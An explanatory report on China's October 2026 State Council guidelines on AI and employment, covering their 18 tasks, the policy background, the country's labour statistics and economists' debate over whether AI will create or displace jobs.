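# Job creation, new occupations and entrepreneurship measures in China's October 2026 AI employment guidelines

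## What the guidelines are and how they came about

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese government published guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment, with a title that translates roughly as "Opinions on adapting to the development of AI technology and helping to build an employment-friendly mode of development". The State Council, China's cabinet, issued them through its General Office as document number 29 of 2026, dated 16 October. They set out 18 tasks in six areas, according to the state news agency's announcement, 新华社's *国务院办公厅印发《关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见》* (2026). The business news outlet Yicai printed the full text the same day in 第一财经's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026), and the Phoenix news site republished it from the government's website as 中国政府网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026).

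The guidelines' stated aim is to strengthen AI's benefits for employment and to reduce displacement, the loss of work when AI does tasks that people used to do for pay. The benefits include new openings, improvements to existing posts, higher job quality and more people starting businesses. The Chinese verb used for "reduce", 减缓, means to slow or soften. The General Office does not undertake to prevent displacement, so the policy relies heavily on new jobs to replace any that disappear.

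### An instruction to officials

In Chinese government practice, an "opinion" (意见) is a document in which a higher body sets out how lower ones should handle an important matter. The first line of the guidelines addresses them to the governments of all provinces, autonomous regions and centrally run cities, and to the ministries and agencies of the State Council. Companies, universities and workers are not addressed, although many of the tasks concern what companies and universities do. The measures can reach these groups only through further action by a ministry or local government.

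In China, the National People's Congress and its standing committee pass laws, and the State Council can issue administrative regulations, which also have legal force. The guidelines are an opinion, which is neither, so a citizen cannot go to court to claim what they describe. In task 6, for example, the General Office encourages firms to experiment with an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected staff before introducing AI on a large scale and help them move to other work. An employee who gets no warning has only the rights that existing labour law provides.

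The document does carry weight with officials, because provinces and ministries answer to the State Council. The closing section directs them to implement the guidelines in a way that suits local conditions. It makes the human resources departments and the development and reform departments at every level of government responsible for coordination, and it requires major matters to be reported to the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. How much each task requires depends on its wording, which ranges from firm instruction to mild encouragement.

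The text of the guidelines printed by 第一财经 contains no job target, budget or deadline, although this type of document can include them. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which was also issued as an opinion and has the same list of recipients, sets numerical goals, including a penetration rate above 70% for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. The guidelines set no comparable number for jobs created by AI, so there is no official measure for judging later whether they succeeded or failed.

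### The 18 tasks

The table gives the tasks in shortened form, with their official numbers.

| Area | Tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening AI's job-creating effect | 1. AI jobs in emerging fields<br>2. Small firms' capacity to keep and add staff<br>3. New forms of AI employment and entrepreneurship<br>4. New AI occupations | **Creating work** (1–4) |
| An employment-friendly path for AI upgrading | 5. AI job potential in traditional sectors<br>6. Softening displacement<br>7. Employment risk assessment | **Creating work** (5); limiting displacement (6–7) |
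| Workers' digital literacy and employability | 8. Joint training of innovative AI talent<br>9. Special AI training plan | **Skills** (8–9) |
| AI in employment policy and services | 10. AI in carrying out employment policy<br>11. Smarter employment services<br>12. Support for people changing jobs | Services |
| Labour rights and social security | 13. Rights of people working alongside AI<br>14. Social insurance for flexible and new forms of work<br>15. Income distribution | Protection |
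| Monitoring and risk response | 16. Monitoring and early warning<br>17. Research on employment effects<br>18. Response to employment risks | Monitoring |

Tasks 1 to 5 are meant to create work, and tasks 8 and 9 are meant to give people the skills for it. Task 5 concerns jobs that AI might open up in manufacturing, farming and services. It is easy to overlook because the General Office placed it next to two tasks about displacement. The other eleven tasks cover softening and assessing displacement, public employment services, workers' rights and insurance, pay, and monitoring risks.

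### From AI Plus to the October guidelines

Much of this had appeared before. The earliest part is in the 2025 opinion just mentioned, which founded AI Plus, China's national programme for spreading AI through the economy and society. The State Council finalised the opinion on 21 August 2025 and released it on 26 August. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, its main passage on employment is a single paragraph under the heading of people's livelihoods.

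Fourteen months later the General Office reused parts of that paragraph almost word for word. Both documents prioritise AI in posts that are dangerous or short of labour (now task 6), steer innovation resources towards areas with high potential for creating jobs (task 7), and promote AI agents as a new form of work (task 15).

A fair part of the guidelines' job-creation programme is existing industrial policy. In 2025 the State Council treated data labelling (marking up text, images or sound so that AI models can learn from them) as a way to improve the supply of data. It listed AI-native companies under industrial development, and open-source communities among the supports for the technology. Tasks 1 and 3 of the guidelines present all three as sources of employment. This overlap matters for judging the programme, since some of the resulting jobs would presumably have come from AI Plus anyway.

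On 27 January 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, China's labour ministry, said at a news conference that it was drafting a separate document on AI and jobs, as Li (2026) reported in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*. The document was part of a package that also included a new five-year employment plan and wider social insurance for gig workers. According to 环球网's *聚焦稳就业保权益 一揽子民生政策将出* (2026), the ministry's working label was a document for "responding to the impact" of AI and promoting employment, and its spokesman was already talking about an "employment-friendly mode of development". The final title included the spokesman's phrase but not the word "impact".

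The State Council's leading group on employment then approved a general jobs plan, the action plan for stabilising and expanding employment, on 30 April 2026, and the government released it on 18 May. Most of its 18 points have little to do with AI. State-owned enterprises, for example, must raise the proportion of their campus recruitment by more than five percentage points. But *China unveils action plan to stabilize employment, expand hiring* (Li, 2026) reports that the plan also promises guidance on AI in traditional industries, encourages companies to retrain workers affected by AI, includes AI skills courses, and aims to expand demand for data labellers and AI trainers. These measures are early versions of tasks 4, 5, 6 and 9.

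On 17 June the State Council released its plan for an "employment-first strategy" in 2026–2030, the period of China's 15th Five-Year Plan. *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026) summarised the plan's aims as overall stability, fuller and fairer employment, and a better match between people and jobs. Lexis China's *State Council Issues the Plan for Implementing the Employment-first Strategy* listed nine key tasks, the second of which is to coordinate industrial development with employment growth. Huang's *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* described the plan as part of a "flurry" of job-market interventions.

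According to Caixin Global, the previous five-year employment plan mentioned AI mainly as a risk, while the June plan makes it part of the employment strategy, both as a source of new occupations and as a way to improve work in older industries. Under the June plan, officials are also to assess major policies and projects for their effect on jobs, and to track how many jobs AI creates and displaces. Tasks 7, 16 and 17 of the October guidelines contain narrower, AI-specific versions of both measures.

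The State Council also set no five-year total for new urban jobs in 2026–2030. The previous plan required more than 55 million, which China reached by August 2025. The State Council kept a ceiling on unemployment, an annual average below 5.5%, and a goal of raising the urban share of employment from 65.6% in 2025 to 68% by 2030. There is still a yearly target, which for 2026 is more than 12 million new urban jobs.

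The last step before the guidelines was a press conference on 10 October, where Li Zhong, a vice-minister at the labour ministry, announced an "action" to adapt to AI and promote employment, as 张 (2026) reported in *人社部：实施适应人工智能发展促就业行动，推动就业向新向优*. 人民日报海外版's *今年前9个月，城镇新增就业1052万人* (2026) lists it as one of five such actions for the years to 2030. The others cover skills training, migrant workers, public employment services and the human resources industry. The General Office dated the guidelines six days after the press conference. In early November the ministry included its role in getting them issued in an account of its work for the year, according to 果 (2026) in *1至9月全国城镇新增就业1052万人*. Together with the January promise, this makes the labour ministry the most likely main sponsor of the text, although it carries the General Office's name and much of its content is industrial policy.

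### The labour market behind the policy

China's headline urban unemployment rate was steady throughout this period, averaging 5.2% in 2025. According to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026), it averaged 5.2% again in the first ten months of 2026 and was 5.1% in October, against an official target of around 5.5% for the year.

Unemployment is much higher among young people. In October 2026 it was 17.2% for those aged 16 to 24, 7.3% for ages 25 to 29 and 3.9% for ages 30 to 59, according to statistics bureau figures reported in 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). Now財經's *【中國經濟】9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026) put the youth rate at 18% in September, down 0.9 points from August, which implies an August rate of 18.9%. It described the August level as a one-year high, while Cheng's *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026) called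 it a record. The current series, which excludes students, began only at the end of 2023, so any record in it covers less than three years.

Cheng linked the rise to graduates entering the labour market, and some of the improvement since August is probably seasonal too. But the education ministry expected a record 12.7 million graduates in 2026, 480,000 more than in 2025.

There is also reason to doubt that the steady overall rate means a steady labour market. In *China's unemployment rate is 5%*, the economist Zhu Tian, of the business school CEIBS, reported that the number of people drawing unemployment benefit at year-end rose from 2.59 million in 2021 to 5.57 million in 2025, an increase of 115%, while the number of people with unemployment insurance grew by only 8.5%. Easier claims procedures explain some of the increase, but the main procedural changes came in 2019 and 2020, and the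 number of recipients kept rising for four years after 2021. Zhu attributes the flat unemployment rate to the many people who lose a regular job and turn to ride-hailing or food delivery, whom the survey then records as employed, however much less they earn.

The figure Chinese officials cite most often is "new urban jobs". It was 12.67 million in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). In *前三季度全国城镇新增就业1052万人*, 张 and 王 (2026) reported from the October press conference that it was 10.52 million for January to September 2026, or 87.7% of the annual target. The Beijing News, which published their report, gave 10.57 million for the same months of 2025, so the pace has hardly changed.

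In the notes to its communiqué, the statistics bureau (国家统计局) defines this measure as the cumulative number of people newly employed in towns during the period, minus "natural attrition", which means people who leave work through retirement or death. It doesn't subtract people who were laid off, who resigned, or whose employer went bankrupt, so it doesn't measure growth in employment. For example, a town might start the year with 1,000 people in work. Over the year, 100 people start jobs, 20 workers retire or die, and 75 lose their jobs and don't find another. The town would report 80 new urban jobs, but employment would have risen by five.

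The national gap is of similar size. Total urban employment reached 475.35 million at the end of 2025, and TrendForce's *China* (2026) put the increase over the year at 1.90 million, after 3.13 million in 2024. In 2025 the official count of new urban jobs was therefore between six and seven times the growth in urban employment. TrendForce attributed the difference to retirements and a shrinking labour force. Retirements cannot explain all of it, because the official definition already subtracts natural attrition. Much of the rest must come from other job losses, people leaving urban work for the countryside or for no work at all, and any flaws in the two sets of statistics.

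The complaint dates back to at least 2019, when the analyst Derek Scissors told Radio Free Asia (*China Claims Job Gains Despite Economic Slump*) that the ministry's 11 million new jobs were a gross figure that left out losses. The measure does subtract natural attrition, but that doesn't include jobs displaced by AI. If one company hires ten data labellers and another replaces twelve clerks with software, the count of new urban jobs rises by ten.

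## The main views on whether policy can make AI create jobs

The count of new urban jobs does not show whether AI creates more work than it destroys, so Chinese officials and economists have debated the question mostly using history and economic theory. Nearly all of them want the state to act, but they disagree about what it should do first. Officials give priority to speeding up job creation. A second group, whose best-known member is the labour economist Cai Fang, regards the outcome as uncertain and wants to reform institutions and steer AI before any large job losses occur. A third group doubts that new jobs will come fast enough and wants to protect workers first.

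The groups overlap a good deal. Geopolitechs' guide to the debate, *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, divides the views into four schools and places Cai in three of them.

### Speeding up job creation

The official case starts from history. Qiu Chaoyi set it out in *人工智能越来越强，咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗？*, published in January in the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily (邱, 2026). Steam engines replaced horse-drawn carriages, assembly lines replaced craft workshops, and machines later replaced some assembly-line workers. People feared mass unemployment at the time, but in Qiu's account, the new technology stimulated investment and consumption, which created many new jobs.

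The economist Peng Wensheng, who used to head the investment bank CICC's research institute, explained how this can happen in *AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧* (彭, 2026). Machines replace some workers, but other workers have to look after them. If one person can look after two machines, a factory that goes from two machines to four needs a second person. Machines also lower costs, which raises people's real incomes and the amount they buy, so employment can grow even when each unit of output takes less labour. Suppose software halves the work of translating a page and the price falls by half. The number of translators then stays the same if customers buy twice as many pages, and rises by half if they buy three times as many.

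Peng also described a dilemma. Investors have put huge sums into AI, and replacing staff is one of the main ways for companies to earn that money back. The investment may prove to be a bubble if AI replaces few people, but unemployment rises if it replaces many and the investment pays off. Avoiding both outcomes requires AI to raise output and demand in other ways too, and Peng left open how strong those effects are compared with replacement.

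Officials add a role for the state to this theory. According to 新华社, the General Office wants "inclusive development", in which new technology and industrial upgrading go together with more jobs and better living standards, and it wants investment in people to accompany investment in physical things. The labour ministry's formula, which Qiu quoted in a second commentary, *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (邱, 2026), is to use AI both to create new posts and to improve traditional ones. Qiu saw openings in new occupations, new forms of work such as platform jobs, and services, but warned that they would turn into jobs only with effort from workers and a continued policy push.

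The strongest version of the official position is that the state only has to bring forward demand for labour that would have come anyway. Geopolitechs reports that experts affiliated with the labour ministry expect new AI-related jobs to match or exceed those lost. They accept that in the past new jobs came later than the losses, but they think AI also helps new industries grow faster, so the gap could be shorter this time, provided policy gives the right guidance.

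Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, argued in 经济学家圈's *江小涓谈AI对就业的影响* (2026) that short online dramas have added more jobs than AI has removed from traditional film and television. Zhang Yansheng, of the China Academy of Macroeconomic Research, cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001, when many people feared for the country's farms, banks and carmakers. He argued that opening up made the economy more efficient at every level and that employment grew as a result, as 赵 (2026) reported in *AI是“抢饭碗”还是“加饭碗”？*.

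China's entry into the WTO is a good example of how experts can overestimate a shock, but it is not a good precedent for the claim that AI will create jobs. Joining the WTO gave Chinese factories more foreign customers for goods that took a lot of Chinese labour to make. AI brings no such customers, and it competes directly with some of that labour.

In January, Qiu cited as evidence the more than 70 new occupations that China had recognised in the previous five years and the number of new urban jobs, but that number does not account for displacement.

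### Preparing institutions and steering AI

Cai Fang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, spoke on 21 October at the 2026 Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai. The government published the guidelines two days later, so the speech was not a comment on them, though much of the press covered the two together. 新浪财经's *当AI重塑劳动力市场，制度应如何前瞻适配？* (2026) includes a transcript.

Cai said that macroeconomic data did not yet show a shock to employment, in China or elsewhere. But there were signs in hiring, with companies taking on fewer new programmers and some employers neither recruiting nor dismissing people while they waited to see what happened. He called this "a brief quiet period" and expected larger effects after it. He thinks the government should move quickly because this period gives it time to prepare.

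Cai accepts the official mechanism in principle. If AI raised productivity at once, he said, the gains could pay for new demand and new jobs. But he thinks the gains will probably come late. Research from Stanford University suggests that productivity follows a J-shaped curve after a major new technology. Companies first spend money on reorganising work and retraining staff, and output per worker stays flat or dips before it climbs. A company can cut staff in one department long before the business as a whole becomes more productive, so jobs can disappear before there are any gains to pay for new ones. In a bad case, Cai said, incomes would grow slowly and become more unequal, which would weaken demand and in turn hold back productivity growth.

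亓 (2026), in *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期*, reports Cai Fang's remarks on the "Engels' pause", the long period in the British industrial revolution when output soared but wages hardly moved. Cai said historians tend to skip the gap between losing the old jobs and gaining the new ones because they know how it ended. He added that this shock, unlike past ones, is happening to us.

He also sees AI as different from earlier waves of technology, which were painful but eventually created many new jobs. AI is starting with relatively skilled work, so he thinks the people it displaces can only move down to jobs where they produce and earn less.

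In a November essay, *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”* (蔡, 2026), Cai roughly estimates job losses by subtracting the net growth of urban employment from the number of new urban jobs. He calls the difference "job destruction", and for 2025 it was about 10.8 million. This figure is far too broad to measure displacement by AI, but Cai uses it to track the trend. He says job creation has been fairly stable over the past decade or so, while destruction has grown, partly because of automation.

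His proposals at the summit went well beyond job creation. He wants wide access to AI, especially for young people, whose entry-level skills are losing value, and older workers, who may face a new gap because of the technology. He wants the government to guide and regulate AI applications so that they make workers more capable, and he would extend the idea of AI "alignment" from the technology to social and industrial policy. He also wants social protection to cover everyone, because it will become harder to tell whether a person lost a job through bad luck or a general shock.

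The part of Cai's programme most relevant to job creation is his case for services. He recommends developing industries with elastic demand but low labour productivity before they are needed. Elastic demand means that people buy a lot more when prices fall or their incomes rise. Low productivity makes services such as elderly care expensive, but it also means that each extra unit of service takes many workers. If one carer can look after five elderly people, 500 more clients require 100 more carers. If new equipment lets each carer look after ten, the same 500 clients require only 50.

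Carers who each look after five people cannot earn much from what those five can afford, so somebody else has to pay. Cai himself regards it as a loss when skilled people move into less productive work. He argues that high productivity elsewhere should support such services, and that people's jobs and incomes should be "moderately decoupled" from their individual productivity. This would need public spending, wage subsidies or some other transfer, and in his reported remarks he does not explain how to finance it.

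Other economists have made related arguments for services. *AI会抢走我们的工作吗？* (潘, 2026) reports that Lu Ming, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, calls services humanity's "last moat". Lu argues that it pays to build a machine for a frequent, standard task such as sweeping a floor. In restaurants and elderly care, many requests are rare and irregular, and each additional ability makes the machine more expensive. Cao Yuanzheng, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, estimates in *灵活就业不是新问题，社会保障需要新答案* (曹, 2026) that as China's economy shifted towards services, the number of jobs from each percentage point of growth rose from 1.2 million to nearly 2 million.

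It is less clear whether Chinese households will spend enough. Qiu noted in March that retail sales of services grew by an average of 10.4% a year from 2022 to 2025. But Wang Yan and Wu Yijun of Boston University, in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* (王 and 吴, 2026), point out that total retail sales of consumer goods were only 0.4% higher in August 2026 than a year before, while value added in high-tech manufacturing was up 16.7%. Elastic demand is hard to rely on in an economy that produces much more than its households want to buy.

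At a seminar on 22 October, Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, gave another reason why institutions matter in this view. 东方财富网's *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026) summarises the discussion. Wang argues that the Engels' pause recurs in industrial revolutions and is caused by the relations of production that form around a technology, meaning who owns it, who works for whom and who gets the proceeds. In his account, rich countries left this phase because workers won collective bargaining over wages, a finer division of labour created more employment, and unequal exchange let these countries extract value from poorer ones. Digital technology is now changing all of those conditions, so even if the pause was temporary before, his account gives no reason to expect it to end by itself. He suggested sharing the gains, improving labour relations, supporting innovation in small firms, and cooperating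 internationally.

Jiang was optimistic about short dramas but said that existing tax rules work against hiring. Companies that buy equipment can receive value-added tax refunds and other relief, while those that take on staff have no comparable, stable incentive. She would change the rules to favour employers that keep or add workers.

Some academic research supports treating the outcome as open. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University reviewed research on AI, employment and inequality in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (李 and 王, 2026). They concluded that AI's effect depends on whether firms actually adopt it, which tasks it replaces or improves, what skills workers have, how companies reorganise, and the surrounding institutions and markets. Policy can influence most of these factors, but a government that wants to steer AI towards employment also needs to know in advance whether a particular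 application will raise or lower employment, which is much harder.

### Protecting workers first

The third view is based on how fast AI might spread. Xing Ziqiang, Morgan Stanley's chief economist for China, told a September conference that steam power, electricity and the internet took decades to spread, which gave the labour market two or three generations to adjust, while AI might take about ten years. 潘 reports that Xing was hopeful about the long run but thought policy could not simply wait for new jobs. Economists at Singapore Management University similarly warned of a narrow window in 大声思考's *AI能说会干，留给我们的窗口期还有多久？* (2026).

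Mário Centeno, a former governor of Portugal's central bank, went further on the panel with Cai. He said governments should prepare for a net fall in jobs, because most economies are close to full employment, so a shock would hit them at a high point, and no labour market can quickly match every displaced worker with a new opening. Centeno also expects many new occupations that nobody has yet imagined, but creating more jobs does not necessarily solve the problem of matching workers to them.

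Wei Qijia and Liu Enzhi make two of the clearest calls for protection in China, though neither forecasts a shortage of jobs in the remarks reported in Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Wei is a researcher at the State Information Center, which belongs to China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. He said that China should neither exaggerate AI's impact on employment nor avoid the problems, and should separate the long-term trend from the pains of transition. He proposes sorting applications by type and restraining "non-essential" displacement that brings no gain in social welfare. Liu, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's School of Marxism, wants a better social security system so that workers affected by industrial change have a stable income during the transition.

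Wei's idea is plausible because a company can gain from replacing staff even when society does not, as the tax rules that Jiang described show. Suppose a clerk costs 100,000 yuan a year and software that does the same work costs 105,000. Tax relief worth 10,000 yuan would make the software cheaper for the company. If it then switched to the software, the clerk would lose a job, the public would lose tax revenue and customers would get the same service. Correcting the tax would prevent this without anyone having to inspect the company. A ministry that tried to judge applications one at a time would need information that only the companies have.

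Wang and Wu proposed a more forceful measure, a social security levy on companies that replace staff with AI on a large scale. It would fund unemployment support, training and pensions. They advise against charging by the number of AI agents and would instead look at changes in profit, value added and the wage bill. They present the levy as an idea that needs more study, but the problem behind it is real. Employers' pension contributions depend on wages, so if profits grow faster than wages, the pension system misses much of the growth.

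Two further arguments cast doubt on job creation as a goal. In a 2025 paper summarised by 张 (2026) in *悲观者正确，乐观者前行*, Yao Wei and Jiang Qian expect total employment to hold up for some time but polarise, with middle-skilled office jobs shrinking and many people ending up in insecure, low-skilled work. They criticise optimists for assuming that displaced people will automatically move into social and caring work, when somebody has to organise and fund it. Cao thinks that if AI replaces labour on a large scale, employment may not be the final answer, and that China should explore a basic income. In the meantime, he proposes that the government buy public-service posts for people with weaker skills.

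One objection is that protection alone can slow a useful technology and leave people dependent. Li Jia's *保岗位还是保工人* (李, 2026) answers part of this objection by proposing to protect workers rather than their current jobs. Companies would be free to change jobs and adopt AI, but workers would keep basic protection, training and help with finding work. China Youth Daily's *“短暂的安静期”，政策应对最好的窗口期* (2026) similarly describes the guidelines as meant to let workers respond earlier, not to slow technology down.

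### Whether AI will do the new tasks too

History supports the official view only if people, rather than AI, get the new work. In the past people got it because the machines of the time could not do it. A power loom displaced weavers, but it could not keep the mill's accounts or sell its cloth. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the same model can write code, answer customers and prepare reports. When a new task appears, a company can try the model on it before hiring anybody.

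The effect of new work on employment depends on how much of it AI does. Suppose AI removes 100 jobs and new products create enough work for 120 people. If people do all of that work, employment rises by 20. If AI does a third of it, only 80 jobs are left for people and employment falls by 20. Policies that help new industries grow would increase the amount of work without changing the share that goes to people.

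Cai comes close to making this argument in his November essay. He writes that AI's abilities are improving steadily while traditional human skills improve more and more slowly, and that schools concentrate on abilities in which people are at a disadvantage to AI. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and social contact are easy for people but hard for machines, while the reverse is true of mathematics. If that holds, people will keep some of the new tasks.

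Other factors also limit how far AI replaces workers. Ekkehard Ernst, chief economist for macroeconomics at the International Labour Organization, spoke of a "verification tax", meaning that people have to check what AI produces because it makes mistakes. He also noted that a software engineer may spend only a third of the day writing code and the rest in meetings and planning. In an OECD survey of 8,000 employers, which China Youth Daily also reported, only 1% to 2% of firms using AI had cut staff because of it.

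These facts are better evidence about the present than about the next five years. Checking takes less time as models make fewer mistakes, and agents can already do some planning. The limits on automation seem most durable where the customer wants a human being, as in much of elderly care. They look weakest for digital work such as labelling data or testing AI systems. This is a problem for the guidelines because tasks 1 and 4 depend on that kind of work for new jobs.

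Zhang Jie, a professor at Renmin University of China, accepts that AI substitutes for workers but is still hopeful. In an interview with the Beijing Daily, *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (丰, 2026), Zhang said that the core value of the internet was to connect, while AI's distinctive power is to substitute, and that the limits of what it can replace keep moving. Zhang sees the guidelines as a way to prevent a huge short-term shock. But Zhang thinks China need not magnify its anxiety, because the state can regulate the pace of AI and has a system for training people and creating posts. Zhang also argues that tourism, culture and modern services are growing and can make up for the jobs that disappear.

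Zhang said the risk is controllable if the technology and industries change step by step, giving people time to move and retrain. Xing doubts that this condition will be met. AI Plus also aims to spread AI quickly, so officials would have to slow a programme they are under orders to advance.

### Where the views part

In existing industries, officials expect AI to make factories, farms and services more productive and then to increase employment there, whereas Cai expects job losses to come before the gains. For the AI industry itself, the dispute is about how many jobs it can provide and who could fill them. In a 2025 article that Geopolitechs translated, Gong Piming, of the same academy as Zhang Yansheng, cited a ministry estimate that China lacks more than five million AI professionals, with ten openings for each qualified person. A few months later, Qiu gave a ratio of 3.5 for AI technicians.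 Neither ratio shows how many of the openings displaced clerks could fill.

New occupations are central to Qiu's optimism, but recognising an occupation does not by itself create jobs in it. Views also differ on small firms and start-ups. Su Jian, an economist at Peking University, wants to make it cheaper for small companies to experiment, and Jiang notes that people can earn money from short dramas with only a few thousand viewers. Ernst, by contrast, fears that a few large companies will keep most of the gains from AI. Officials plan to subsidise more than ten million training places in 2026, but Gong complains that curricula change slowly and that vocational courses are poorly targeted and reach too few people.

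Other commentators focus on implementation. Yan Se, in *从工业革命历史看人工智能冲击与制度回应* (颜, 2026), argues that the most important thing now is to put policies into effect. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority* found that the June employment plan "explores" and "researches" far more than it builds. That criticism predates the October guidelines, but it also applies to them wherever the General Office only encourages companies or local governments to act.

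## Does AI in existing industries add or remove jobs?

Task 5 is the General Office's plan for finding new jobs in industries that existed long before AI, where most people in China work. Its success depends on the net job effect, which is the number of jobs AI creates minus the number it eliminates. Most Chinese studies of the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 found that AI raised companies' demand for staff, but the most detailed study of industrial robots found that they reduced employment in the cities most exposed to them. Since late 2023, job advertisements for the occupations whose tasks best suit language models have fallen relative to those for other occupations. None of this research measures the net effect for the whole country.

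### What task 5 asks for

Under the first half of task 5, as printed by 第一财经, officials are to promote "human-machine collaboration" (人机协作) as factories and farms adopt AI, and to look for digital jobs in these older sectors. The General Office does not define the phrase. A worker who sets up a welding robot and checks its seams would presumably count, as would a farmer who uses a drone and image-recognition software to decide where to spray. Collaboration requires some people to remain in the process, but not any particular number, so a workshop that replaces ten welders with seven robots and three welders is also an example.

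The second half covers services, which the General Office wants provided in new, AI-driven ways. Producer services, which businesses buy from other businesses (logistics, design and accounting, for example), should become more specialised and move into higher-value work. Consumer services should become better, more varied and more convenient, with new settings for "experience" and "personalised" consumption. The stated aim is to increase the number of people services can employ. The General Office sets no such aim for industry or farming, where it mentions only tapping opportunities. This difference fits Cai Fang's view that services are the best place to look for new jobs.

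A labour ministry programme gives some idea of what the services half could mean in practice. The Shanghai government's *China outlines initiative to boost employment in service sector* (2026) lists its five fields: domestic services; care for children and the elderly; culture, tourism and sports; hotels and catering; and producer services. The measures include an elderly care network covering counties, townships and villages, affordable childcare, and support for sports events and winter tourism. Digital technology is only a small part of these measures, and most of the jobs would come from more care and travel, whether or not AI is used.

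### How saved labour can turn into new jobs

As Peng Wensheng argued, AI can create new work to replace the labour it saves if lower costs lead to lower prices and higher sales. It may also create tasks that nobody did before, such as checking an AI system's decisions. AI adds jobs overall only if these two effects create more jobs than it displaces.

Consider a hypothetical company that makes 1,000 units a year with 100 workers. If AI cuts the labour needed for each unit by 30%, the company needs only 70 workers for the same output. To keep all 100 employed, it has to sell about 1,429 units (1,000 ÷ 0.7), 43% more than before.

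Whether customers will buy that many depends on the price and on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose wages make up half of the cost of each unit, the AI costs nothing, and the company passes the whole saving on to customers. A 30% cut in labour then lowers the price by 15%. With a constant elasticity *e*, the number of jobs afterwards, as a proportion of the number before, is

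0.70 × 0.85^(−*e*)

This equals one when *e* is about 2.2, so demand has to be quite sensitive to price for no jobs to be lost. At an elasticity of 1, sales rise by only about 18%, to 1,176 units. Making them takes 82 workers, so employment falls by about 18%.

The result depends a good deal on the share of the company's costs that goes to wages. The next table varies that share and keeps the 30% labour saving and the other assumptions.

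| Wages as a share of cost | Fall in price | Elasticity needed to keep every job | Change in jobs at an elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 5.8 | −26% |
| 50% | 15% | 2.2 | −18% |
| 80% | 24% | 1.3 | −8% |
| 100% | 30% | 1.0 | 0% |

A highly automated factory can therefore save a lot of labour without lowering its prices much, because wages are a small part of its costs. The same percentage saving in labour would lower prices far more at a cleaning company, where wages are a larger share of costs. This is one reason to expect more from task 5 in services than in heavy industry, provided people buy more of the service when its price falls.

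These figures are optimistic because companies may keep part of the saving. If the company in the example passed on only half of it, the price would fall by 7.5% and the elasticity needed to keep every job would rise from 2.2 to 4.6. There is some Chinese evidence that companies do this. He and Mao (2025), in *人工智能、企业市场势力与劳动收入份额*, found that AI increases companies' market power and reduces labour's share of income, most of all in mature companies and concentrated markets. AI suppliers can also keep part of the saving. Li and Wang's Peking University review describes a model by Athey and Morton in which a foreign AI supplier with market power captures the gains through usage fees, so domestic prices may not fall at all.

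However, job losses in one industry may be offset elsewhere in the economy. Customers who pay less for a product can spend the difference on something else. As Li and Wang point out, people with higher incomes tend to spend more on health care, education and entertainment, which need a lot of labour. The 18 workers who lose their jobs in the example might find work in a hospital or a hotel, though perhaps in another city and at lower pay.

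New tasks are the hardest part to predict. The standard way of thinking about them is a 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Li and Wang set out. Production consists of a range of tasks, ordered from *N* − 1 to *N*, and machines do all those below a point *I*. In the simplest version, labour's share of income is

*s* = *N* − *I*

Automation raises *I*, which reduces workers' share of income, while new tasks raise *N*, which increases it. If *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, workers receive 60% of income. Automation that moves *I* to 0.5 cuts their share to 50%, and new tasks that move *N* to 1.1 restore it to 60%. Labour demand in the model also depends on the balance between automation and new tasks.

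The model assumes that people will get the new tasks, which is less certain with AI than it was with earlier machines. Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, extended the model to include AI's ability to learn by itself and found that the expected effect on employment became worse, with a risk of higher unemployment and a wider income gap. They suggest a gradual, planned cut in statutory working hours, which would spread the remaining work among more people. The General Office's 18 tasks do not include such a cut.

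### What robots did to employment in Chinese cities

Industrial robots are a useful precedent for the factory half of task 5, because China has used them on a large scale for more than a decade. According to figures collected in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a paper on simulating factory work, China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States combined. Yet in 2024 it had 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, against 307 in the United States and 1,220 in South Korea. China still has a lot of room for further automation, and production workers make up nearly 16% of its employment.

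*How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) uses a national household survey to follow 7,098 people who had non-farm wage jobs in 2010, with interviews every two years until 2016. To measure each city's exposure to robots, it weights the national number of robots per thousand workers in each industry by that industry's share of the city's employment in 2000. A city with many car and electronics workers in 2000 therefore counts as highly exposed once robots spread through those industries.

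A simple comparison between cities could mislead, since a factory might buy robots because local workers were already leaving. Giuntella and colleagues therefore predicted exposure to robots in China from their spread in the same industries in nine European countries. Car makers in Germany or Italy buy robots when the technology improves, regardless of the labour market in Wuhan.

They found that an increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between cities and years) made a person 5.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. The average employment rate in the sample was 81%, so this is a fall of about 7%. Unemployment rose by 4.3 points. People who kept their jobs earned about 8% less per hour but worked 8% longer, and their annual earnings did not change significantly.

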